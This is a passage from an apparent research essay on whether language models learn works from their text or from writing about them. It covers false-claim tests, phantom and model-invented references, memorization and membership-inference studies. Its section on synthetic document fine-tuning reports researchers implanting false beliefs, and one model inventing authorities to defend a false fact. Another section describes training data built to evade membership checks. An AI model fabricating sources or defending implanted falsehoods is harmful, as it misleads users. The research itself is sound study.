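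When asked whether each film mentions Hitler, GPT-5 said yes for over two thirds of them, though only 11.6% mention him by name. It accepted its own false scenes far less often, probably because they contradicted the plot. A model that has learned that Andy Dufresne gets away in *The Shawshank Redemption* can reject a scene in which the police recapture him. But someone could mention Hitler in passing in almost any film without contradicting the plot. A model that has only been trained on texts about a book would have the same problem when a user asks about a minor detail, much as reviews of Pell's monograph can't show whether it mentions smuggling.

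Dutta and colleagues describe the results for novels as similar, with DeepSeek and Gemini again highly vulnerable to false claims and Claude resisting even more firmly. They suggest that the firmer resistance may be because developers use Project Gutenberg extensively in training. If so, training on the full text would help a model resist false claims about it. But the most downloaded novels are also among the most discussed, and DeepSeek and Gemini often accepted false claims about the same books. The study did not vary the models' training data, so it cannot test this explanation.

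The method also has no independent record of what happens in each work. If a model labels a real scene as false and later accepts it, HAUNT counts the correct answer as a failure. In an extra test on 162 of the most-cited scientific papers, the models mostly resisted false claims, but Dutta and colleagues note that models probably know such famous papers well. Little-known monographs, where models have less knowledge to check claims against, remain untested.

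### What an answer can reveal

A model could produce a correct plot summary from the book or from writing about it, and the books used in these studies make the two sources especially hard to tell apart. Hicke and colleagues selected novels with a full text on Project Gutenberg and a plot summary on Wikipedia, so a model trained on much of the web was probably trained on both. The other three studies also used famous works.

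Coronado-Blázquez's fifty books come closest to a useful comparison, because they include both nineteenth-century classics, whose full text is free online, and modern novels still in copyright. If training on the full text made much difference, models should have summarized the classics better. Coronado-Blázquez found no such pattern. However, developers may have trained on many of the modern novels too, and scoring summaries against study guides would hide much of the benefit of knowing the text itself.

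Errors are more informative when their source is recognizable. If a model gives Victor Frankenstein an assistant called Igor, it almost certainly learned this from films or writing about them, because Mary Shelley's novel has no such character. But the error does not show that the training data lacked the novel. Suppose a model trained only on adaptations and commentary would mention Igor in 50% of its answers, and a model also trained on the novel would do so in 40%. The error would then be only 1.25 times as likely from a model that was not trained on the novel as from one that was.

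The error must also be one a model is unlikely to make by guessing. A wrong date that appears in only one review of Pell's monograph would qualify, but the mistaken idea that the port was in decline would not, because a model could guess it from the title.

A better study would choose books according to what the training data contains. With a model whose data is public, such as OLMo, researchers could find novels that are present in full but hardly discussed elsewhere in the data, and others that are discussed at length but whose text is missing. They could ask the model the same kinds of questions about both groups, including some on details that reviewers rarely mention, and check the answers against the books instead of study guides.

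## References that have no text behind them

Outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can be sure it doesn't include the full text of a paper nobody wrote or a book with no surviving copies. The data contains at most references to the nonexistent paper, though it may also contain summaries of the lost book and quotations from it by people who read it. When a model describes what the nonexistent paper argues, it has either made the argument up or borrowed it from other works.

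### A paper that nobody wrote

The best-known example is older than today's chat models. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, found a reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. It cited "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* (2000). Kroonenberg could not find the paper. A journal with almost the same name existed, but its first issue came out in 2002, and Hanraads seemed to have published nothing else. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one.

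On 24 October 2017, the citation database Web of Science listed 398 works that cited Van der Geer. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. Harzing found that the likely cause was a template one conference gave its authors. It contained a sample paper for them to overwrite with their own text, and the sample's reference list included Van der Geer. Some authors apparently forgot to delete the sample reference. Because Procedia had published nearly 85,000 papers, this mistake in fewer than 0.5% of them was enough to produce hundreds of citations.

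Some papers cited the phantom in support of a claim, which the template does not explain. Harzing looked up the 20 most-cited papers that listed it and could open 12. In eight of these, the phantom supported a statement unrelated to scientific writing. Other citing papers used it for claims about semiconductors, blood pressure or resistance to cancer drugs. Harzing suspects that numbered references are partly the cause, because a wrong number is hard to spot, and that typesetting software may have had a bug. Two years later, in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), Harzing counted more than 500 citations of the phantom.

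From all these papers, a model could learn three surnames, a title, a year and a page range, repeated hundreds of times in nearly the same form, but nothing about what the cited paper argues. If a user asked for a summary, the model could still offer sensible advice about clear titles and short sentences, taken from real writing guides, and the user would have no copy to check it against.

Harzing's two articles are about human authors, not language models. Anyone who now tested a model by asking it to summarize the made-up paper would have to allow for the publicity. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) and many newspapers reported that the paper was made up, so a model might decline because it had learned this from the news. Its refusal would not show that it could detect when a title has no text behind it.

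### Invented references in published papers

Language models now put many more nonexistent references into the literature than before. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles.

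Software first searched for each cited title in an index built from two bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Then GPT-4o mini set aside references to non-academic sources and repaired titles that the software had extracted incorrectly. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched, and the researchers searched Google Scholar for these.

Some real references always fail to match, so a title that was still missing was not necessarily invented. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers treated that earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it.

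| Collection | References checked | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number evidently covers the whole collection, since 0.27% of the sample's references would be only about a tenth of that number. The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024. If the trends continued after August, about 147,000 invented references entered the four collections in 2025.

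In the study, several patterns suggest that language models caused most of the rise. The timing fits, and among arXiv papers, those whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing had more unmatched references. Most of the increase also came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, as one would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions without looking each one up.

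Many of the authors named in these references do not exist. Zhao and colleagues found that the listed authors were 22.2% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's profile. When they did match one, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This is a plausible result of next-token prediction, because a model that assembles a reference from probable pieces would tend to choose names that appear often in its training data.

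Moderators and editors catch some of these references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through. The researchers also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the preprints' invented references were still there.

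### How invented references could reach later models

Once an invented reference is published, other documents can repeat it. Google Scholar lists some works only because other documents cite them, so an author who looks up a suspicious title may find an entry that seems to confirm it. The share of references that have such an entry but no real publication has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

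Zhao and colleagues measured the process up to this point. They expect it to continue, because developers often train models on open-access papers, including those in the collections the team studied. Later models would then learn references that earlier models had invented. But the team did not train any models or examine any training data, so this is a prediction.

Later models seem likely to learn some phantom titles from published reference lists, though the size of the effect is hard to guess. Research on memorization suggests that a model learns little from seeing a title once, in a single paper. It would probably learn more from a title that appears in several hundred reference lists. Models might also suggest the same plausible title to many users, so a phantom could spread without anyone copying it from an earlier paper. If a later model recognized the title, it could be less likely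 to decline a question about what the paper says.

Copying would also cause the study to miss phantom references. During the Google Scholar search, the researchers accepted a title if several papers consistently cited it. This rule is sensible for obscure works that databases have missed, but "The art of writing a scientific article" would easily pass too. The method stops counting a reference as invented once enough authors have repeated it, so it may miss more of them as the problem grows.

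A search for titles also cannot detect a real work cited for a claim it does not contain. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common and harder to find. We should also expect it from secondhand exposure, since a model that wrongly credits Pell with the fraud theory could still get every detail of the reference right.

### Asking a model who wrote it

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) presented an early method for catching invented references that relied on the model alone. They had six models each suggest five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and classed a title as real if Bing found it on the web. By this standard, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models, which included ChatGPT and three versions of Llama 2, invented more. These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak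 evidence about current ones.

The researchers asked the model directly whether the work existed, repeating the question ten times and recording how often it said yes. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name the authors in three separate sessions and then rate how much the three lists overlapped. The idea comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. The names should stay the same if the model had learned a real reference and change each time if it was guessing.

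With GPT-4, the best direct question scored 0.887 and the question about authors scored 0.878, where guessing would score 0.5. Averaging the two kinds of question worked better than either alone. Neither kind was effective with the smaller Llama models.

GPT-4 had invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, the model named Hillier and Lieberman every time, because the title resembled that of their real textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*. These consistent answers made the invented book look real. The method could also make a real reference look invented, when a model had learned the title but could not recall who wrote it.

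Van der Geer's paper would probably pass for a different reason. Hundreds of reference lists pair the title with the same three surnames, so a model that had learned them would give the same answer in every session. Bing would also find the title on the web, and the researchers would have classed it as real. That would be correct by their own definition, since they were looking for references with no basis in the training data, but someone who wants to know whether the paper exists would get the wrong answer. The method also cannot show whether a model was trained on a source text, because the model can learn the author's name from footnotes alone.

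Questions about the contents might work better. Agrawal and colleagues suggest asking for notable details of a work and comparing the answers. If the work does not exist, the answers should differ on details the title does not suggest. They could still agree on details it does suggest, so the questions would have to avoid those.

Newer tools mostly avoid this problem by looking references up. Zhao and colleagues describe a growing number of automated checkers and think they could greatly reduce invented titles if publishers adopted them. A checker has to find the actual work, for example on a publisher's page, because a citation database may list the invented reference too. Reliable methods for detecting real works cited for claims they do not make are still in development.

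### Training models on things that never happened

A phantom reference gives a model a title with no contents. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers do the reverse by inventing detailed contents and training models on thousands of documents that treat them as real. This resembles the experiments with invented events, except that many of the invented facts contradict something the model has already learned.

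Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each one, a language model described a world in which the claim was true, then wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from the believable (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to the absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance).

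The researchers tested whether a model would merely repeat a claim or treat it like other knowledge, a difference they call belief depth. Some tests checked whether the model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven. In other tests, the researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four rounds.

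Most of the believable claims held up well. The models applied them in indirectly related tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen 3 32B. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

The beliefs were weakest where they contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could find the error in a text stating that law when the researchers asked it to.

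Probes gave similar results. A standard probe for true and false statements generally classed the implanted claims as true, except for the most absurd. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained stricter probes to tell the two sets apart. These identified most of the false claims but missed the most believable ones. Even a successful probe may have detected differences in wording rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

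Models usually began to learn a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The results hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the documents to feature real people and institutions, fictional ones, or none that a reader would recognize. More varied documents barely affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of a claim in other contexts. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models learn facts best from many different wordings.

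These results show that descriptions alone can lead a model to treat a claim like ordinary knowledge, as the trained models often did, even when the events described never happened. Enough varied reviews of a nonexistent monograph would probably have the same effect, and a model could then discuss its argument as confidently as that of a real book. Few scholarly books get 2,000 reviews, but that figure comes from fine-tuning on claims that often had to displace existing knowledge. A book that contradicts nothing the model has learned might need fewer.

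Slocum and colleagues also asked the models what false information their recent training had contained. After fine-tuning on the synthetic documents alone, models sometimes named the implanted claim. But they named it about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned. They mentioned the claim because its subject had become prominent, not because they had a record of where it came from. Adding web pages to the training data and a special marker to the start of each synthetic document almost removed the effect.

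Training on one false claim can also affect how a model handles unrelated names. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. The fine-tuned models were worse than the original at telling real names from invented ones.

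Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about many false facts, stating the relevant fact before each document. The model largely kept its ability to tell real names from invented ones, but in one published example it made up authorities to support a false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. A model that has learned something false may therefore also invent references for it.

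Clearly labelling a claim as false may not prevent this. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. This happened with every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and also when the documents labelled the claim as fictional. Mayne and colleagues argue that models can learn the negation but tend to lose it with further training. They studied claims, not references, so it is only a possibility that articles exposing Van der Geer's paper as a fake make some models more likely to treat it as real.

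### Lost works as a test

Lost books would make a good natural test, although none of the experiments above used them. Livy's history of Rome is especially suitable because only 35 of its 142 books survive, some with gaps, but short ancient summaries survive for nearly all 142. Researchers could ask a model the same questions about surviving and lost books, including what happens in each, how it opens in Latin and in what order Livy tells the events. For a lost book, a model could use the summary to say what happens, but any Latin opening it gave would be invented unless another ancient writer had quoted the real one.

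A model might also borrow a passage from Johann Freinsheim, a seventeenth-century scholar who wrote Latin replacements for the lost books. The researchers would have to compare any Latin the model produced with Freinsheim's text as well as with the surviving fragments.

If a model were asked to quote a lost book, a wrong answer would be more informative than a refusal. A model that confidently supplied an opening sentence could not have learned that wording from the book itself. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because many reference works state which books of Livy are lost, and a model could decline to quote Book 20 simply because it had learned that the book no longer exists. Less famous lost works would reduce this problem, but a model is also likely to know less about them.

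## Testing from outside whether the text itself was in training

When a book survives and other people have written about it, an outsider cannot rule out in advance that a model was trained on the book, on writing about it, or on both. A test can help only if a model trained on the book would produce a given result much more often than a model trained only on writing about it.

Suppose that the training data is equally likely to have held the full text of Pell's monograph (*T*) or only reviews and citations of it (*S*). After a test result *E*, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

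$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

The table applies the rule to three results. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

| Result | Probability after training on the full text | Probability after training on descriptions only | Chance that the data held the full text (0.50 before the test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarizes the argument correctly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
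| The model reproduces a 50-token passage that nobody has quoted | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.995 |
| The model fails to reproduce that passage | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.44 |

A correct summary of a book is very weak evidence that the model was trained on its text, because a model can learn the argument about as well from reviews. Reproducing a passage from the book is almost conclusive evidence, even though a model trained on the book would manage it only one time in five. Failing to reproduce the passage is only weak evidence that the book was absent from training, since most models trained on the book would fail too.

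The conclusion also depends on how likely full-text training was before the test. If that probability was 0.10, reproducing the passage would raise it to 0.96, while a correct summary would raise it only to 0.11.

The figure of 0.001 is the least reliable, because a review or web page may have quoted the passage without the tester's knowledge. If that possibility raises the figure to 0.02, success raises the chance that the text was in training from 0.50 to only 0.91. Testing more passages does not make failure much more informative. Twenty failures would lower the chance from 0.50 to about 0.01 if they were independent, but they are not. A model that trained on a single copy of the monograph may have memorized none of it, and would then fail all twenty times.

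### Why fifty tokens

To test for extraction, a researcher prompts the model with a passage from the book and checks whether it continues with the book's next words. Usually the researcher supplies 50 tokens and requires the next 50 to match exactly or almost exactly. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words, according to Cooper (2026), *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

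Short matches are weak evidence of memorization because a model can produce them by ordinary prediction. In the 2026 study of extractable memorization, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. When the target was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have a match in the training data.

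At these rates, a failure is also weak evidence that a text was absent from training. If a model reproduces 0.74% of the passages it trained on, failing on one passage lowers the probability that it trained on that passage from 0.50 to about 0.498. The one-in-five rate in my table would be too high for most texts. Cooper and colleagues go further and treat a failed extraction as no evidence that a text was absent.

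A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can directly calculate the chance that it will generate a passage exactly, even when that chance is tiny, without waiting for it to do so. This works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the companies behind most commercial models restrict access to these probabilities.

### Whole books in Llama 3.1

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They started a new 100-token window every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*, and used the first half of each as the prompt. They counted the second half as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance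 of producing it exactly, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles, and had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. It generated a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words of the first chapter.

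*Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, an Understanding AI article about an earlier version of the study, gives figures under a stricter rule that counted a passage as memorized only if the model had more than a 50% chance of reproducing it. By that rule, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of *Harry Potter* but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey. Llama 1 65B, an older model of similar size, had memorized 4.4% of *Harry Potter*.

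*Sandman Slim* shows how a failed test can mislead. The researchers drew their books from Books3, and Llama 3.1 had trained on that collection, so the model had probably trained on the whole novel. Yet someone who tried a few dozen passages would almost certainly have found no sign of this. Tests of Pell's monograph would probably turn out more like those of *Sandman Slim* than those of *Harry Potter*.

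The contrast could also mean that the model learned *Harry Potter* from other texts that quote it. Understanding AI suggested that Meta might have added fan forums, consumer reviews and student book reports to its training data, all of which quote popular novels. This would explain why the famous books stood out, because far more people discuss *Harry Potter* online than *Sandman Slim*. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the study, replied that quotations would cluster around a few popular passages, while the model had memorized almost half the book. A reader of the article commented that some fan fiction reprints the novel's scenes in full, interspersed with remarks from other characters.

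Lemley's argument has become stronger since the later version found nearly the whole book. Fans have little reason to quote the sentences that move a character from one room to another, so a model that can also recite them must have trained on the complete wording. If some of that wording came from fan fiction, those pages reprinted the book. A famous novel has more complete copies online as well as more quotations, so fame does not specifically favour quotation as the explanation. It is unclear how many copies the model trained on and how much the quotations helped. Lemley noted that some popular books were heavily memorized and others were not, and he had no clear explanation for this.

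### Control books and borrowed lines

Some prose is easy to predict even for a model that has never trained on it. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Books3 with a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In two pairs, the books belonged to the same series and shared characters. The researchers scored every 50-token passage in both books and used the newer book's highest score as the threshold. If a passage in the older book scored above that threshold, the author's style alone was unlikely to explain the score.

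The newer books could contain memorized text too, if they quoted older works. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Lines from a poem that famous would have set the threshold far too high, so the researchers removed from the control books any quotation they could trace online to a source from before training ended.

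The remaining thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). For the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage scored above the threshold.

An outsider limited to a chat window will miss much of what a model has memorized, because most of this text would never appear in a conversation. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Even with 100,000 attempts at each passage, exact extraction would cover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

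These controls distinguish memorized passages from predictable ones, but they don't show whether the model learned a passage from the book itself or from quotations of it. The control book is so recent that the training data should contain neither its text nor any reviews quoting it. The researchers also left the older book untouched. A passage of *The Hunger Games* that appears on a thousand fan pages would clear the threshold even if the model had learned it only from those pages. More than half the novel is above the threshold, so quotations are unlikely to explain all of it, but they would be a plausible explanation for a book with only a few memorized passages.

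A tester with Pell's monograph should therefore choose passages that no review quotes and that Pell did not copy from elsewhere. The extracts from the customs ledger would be poor choices, since another historian may have printed the same entries. Pell's own transitional sentences would be much better, if they are not stock phrases.

### Looking for the passages elsewhere

A tester has to search for other sources a recalled passage might have come from. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, did this for passages that versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 had reproduced from 81 copyrighted books. They searched for the 50 longest distinct passages from each book in two collections of web text, which contain 3.71 trillion and 4.51 trillion tokens.

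About 61% of all passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match in either collection. The researchers argue that a model trained only on scattered excerpts should not be able to reproduce hundreds of consecutive words that do not appear on the web. They also found that 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, another collection of pirated books. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete copies.

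The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single different comma can prevent an exact match. When the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% of the longest passages were still missing. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used the same search tool on classic novels that were certainly in two other training collections, each in many copies. A 140-word paragraph typically had no exact match there either. The search could therefore miss a large share of passages even if the web collections contained all 81 books in full.

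The 13% is better evidence, though scanning errors and small differences between editions could explain some of it. The passages that did have a match are also ambiguous, because a web page with 150 words of a novel might be a review with an unusually long quotation or part of a pirated copy of the whole book. The researchers would have to examine the page around each match to tell which it was.

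The two collections are not the three companies' training data, which none of them has fully disclosed. A model could have learned a passage from some other website if neither collection contains it, or from a book file even if both do. The result makes it more likely that the models trained on complete copies, especially for the longest passages, but it cannot establish what any of them trained on.

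Cooper, who led both studies of extraction from books, published objections to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in September 2026. The objections concern a different measurement in the paper, the share of each book that the models' outputs covered. It counted any run of five consecutive words that matched the book, and pooled the matches from a very large number of outputs. Cooper argued that a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could match by coincidence, or because the prompt had already supplied most of the words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measured share was between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained a matching run of more than 20 words from the relevant excerpt.

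Cooper also wanted the researchers to run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, to see how much coverage it would show for texts the models could not have memorized. The paper includes other controls, but not that one.

These objections mostly do not apply to the search for the longest passages. A run of 150 words is about four times the usual minimum, and Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction. The main text of the critique does not discuss the web search. The 61% figure is less certain, because if the models barely reproduced a book, even its 50 longest passages may be short, and Cooper's doubts about short matches would then apply.

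### Completing a text without an exact copy

Liu and colleagues found, by retraining their models, that near-copies of a passage can let a model complete it even if the training data has no exact copy. They therefore distinguish completion, in which the model produces the rest of a text, from extraction, which also requires proof that the text was in the training data. With a commercial model, an outsider can usually demonstrate only completion.

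They also showed that someone can deliberately train a model to complete a text without the text being detected in the training data. For six chosen texts, they fine-tuned models on data that contained no run of *n* tokens from the text, where *n* was the length a membership check would look for, so the check would find the text absent. The models learned to complete the texts anyway. One method was to train on many fragments of the text, each shorter than *n*.

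This is a serious problem for anyone who has to define membership in a court case or a contract. It matters less to a tester who wants to know whether a model trained on a book, because nobody could prepare such data without having the text. Reviewers do not cut a monograph into hundreds of fragments that together restore its wording. Quotations from a heavily quoted chapter might come closer to doing so, so a tester should avoid such chapters.

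In the 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues replied that the near-copies were a form of membership, and that such results do not make extraction unreliable if a study compares its scores with suitable controls. The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as being in the training data. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that when a model completes a long, unpredictable passage, its training data contained the wording in some form, but neither shows whether that wording was part of a complete book.

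### Tests that look for fainter traces

Extraction misses most of what a model trains on, so researchers have also tried to detect traces too weak to appear in its output, which is called membership inference. The simplest version measures the model's average loss on a text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. However, a plainly written text may have a low loss even if the model did not train on it. More careful versions subtract the loss of a second model that did not train on the text.

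To measure how strong the trace is, researchers need to know what the model would have done without the text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made this comparison using OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released its training data and recipe. They reran a 50-billion-token stage near the end of training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with new documents. They drew these documents from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, choosing one from each pair at random. They then compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on neither document in any pair.

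The main analysis used 4,832 pairs in which a search had found no long overlap with the earlier training data and the model saw the inserted document only once. On average, inserting a document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable relative to its partner. The inserted document gained probability relative to its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure does affect the model's predictions.

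The trace was still too small to identify individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the absent documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If a document had a 50% chance of having been in training, a flag would raise that to 79%. If only one candidate in 500 had been in training, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. This test compared the model against the official run, which an outsider could not do with a commercial model. Without a second model, none of the tests detected more than 1.6% of the inserted documents at the same false-alarm rate.

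The share of scientific papers detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the effect, and documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

The tests worked much better on collections than on single texts. With 13 matched pairs, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A publisher might use this if it had 13 suspect books, 13 comparable unreleased ones, and a closely matched model for comparison. It would not help a historian who wanted to know whether a model had trained on a single monograph.

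Scientific papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable in the rerun, by 0.0421 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The papers that the researchers inserted gained only 0.0232 nats more than their partners. The researchers had inserted many other scientific papers, and training on those appears to have made the whole category easier to predict. Reviews of Pell's monograph might similarly teach a model the names and vocabulary of Wexmouth's harbour, making the monograph's sentences more probable even if the model never trained on it. The experiment did not test reviews, and it used a small model at one stage of training, so the size of that effect is unknown.

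### Copies, fame and near-copies

Nik Khah examined how the signal changes with the number of copies, using models whose training data is public. The study mainly used sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels. For comparison, most of the non-members were the same kind of sentence with one word changed, such as "said" replaced by "remarked".

A test based on loss separated the original mid-book sentences from the non-members with a score of only 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. The score was no higher for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. It rose to 0.83 for twelve famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. But famous lines also appear in quotation collections, essays and speeches, so the signal was strongest for the sentences where a low loss is the weakest evidence that the model trained on the book.

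To control for differences between sentences, Nik Khah compared how two families of models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, handled the same 747 sentences. If exposure mattered, the family whose training data held more copies of a sentence should have done better on it. Within each novel, the correlations were in the expected direction but very weak (−0.08 and −0.07 for the two pairs of models tested), and exposure accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

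These results seem to conflict with the finding that eight exposures are often enough to detect a scientific paper, but the two studies measured different things. Banaei and colleagues scored whole papers, inserted near the end of training, against an almost identical model that had not trained on them. Nik Khah scored single sentences, from books scattered through the full training data, and had no such model for comparison. Nik Khah's conditions made detection harder but are closer to those an outsider faces. That study has a single author and covers only six novels and twelve famous lines, so its estimates are rough.

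A poor choice of comparison texts can make a membership test appear to work. The models preferred the original sentence to its one-word edit in more than 90% of pairs, but the preference was about as strong when the original had one copy as when it had several hundred. Jane Austen's "quite a week", for example, is better English than the edited "rather a week". An evaluator who compared each original with its edit would report an excellent membership test, when the test mostly detected good word choice. For the famous lines, replacing the edits with newly written modern prose raised the score from 0.83 to 0.94 with the same members and model.

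A test can also wrongly flag a text as training data because the model was trained on a near-copy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on news articles, many of which had appeared on several sites with small changes. They set a standard test to flag 1% of absent articles, but it flagged 99.7% of the absent articles that had near-copies in the training data. It flagged absent articles without near-copies at roughly the intended rate.

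When the researchers replaced the near-copies with paraphrases that kept the meaning but hardly any of the wording, the test flagged only 10% of the absent articles, at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Ordinary reviews, which describe a book in the reviewer's words, should therefore cause far fewer false alarms than reprints and long extracts. They could still cause some, since paraphrases affected the scores in another experiment with heavier training. The experiments used fine-tuned models, and the effect may differ in a large model's original training.

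A false alarm of this kind matters much more if the near-copy is a published extract than if it is another edition of the whole book, since in the second case most people would still say that the model trained on the book. If the model had trained on a magazine's slightly cut version of chapter 5 of Pell's monograph, for example, a tester who used only passages from that chapter could wrongly conclude that the model had also trained on the rest.

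### A claim of 90% accuracy

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *As If We've Met Before*, report far better results for whole books. Their method, CopyCheck, averaged a balanced accuracy of 90.1% on LLaMA 7B and 91.6% on LLaMA 2 7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on books inside and outside the training data, so guessing would score 50%.

CopyCheck divides each book into short snippets and fine-tunes the model under test to classify them as seen or unseen. It labels every snippet from the suspected books as seen, even though some of those books may not be in the model's original training data, and labels snippets from books published after the model's release as unseen. It then measures how uncertain the fine-tuned model is about each snippet and classifies the books with low uncertainty as part of the original training data.

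The results could also reflect when the books were published. All the books that the researchers knew to be unseen came out after the start of 2023, while the seen books were older. The recent books among the suspects therefore resembled the unseen ones, so the model received conflicting labels for recent prose but only one label for older prose. A model could learn to label the older books with high confidence and the newer ones with low confidence just by detecting changes in subject or style, without having trained on either group.

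This has happened with other tests. Banaei and colleagues point out that simple classifiers that don't use the model at all have beaten the best reported results on several collections that researchers divided by date or source. CopyCheck's high accuracy could still come partly from the model's memory of the books. If CopyCheck also separated the old books from the new when run on a model trained on none of them, the difference in date would explain at least part of its success. A stronger check would be to choose at random which books to include in training, as the OLMo 2 experiment did with documents.

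### Two recitations

BIG-bench is a large public collection of test questions for language models. Its files include a canary string, which is a notice containing a long random identifier. Developers can search their training data for the identifier and remove any document that contains it. The identifier is practically impossible to guess, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly been trained on text containing it.

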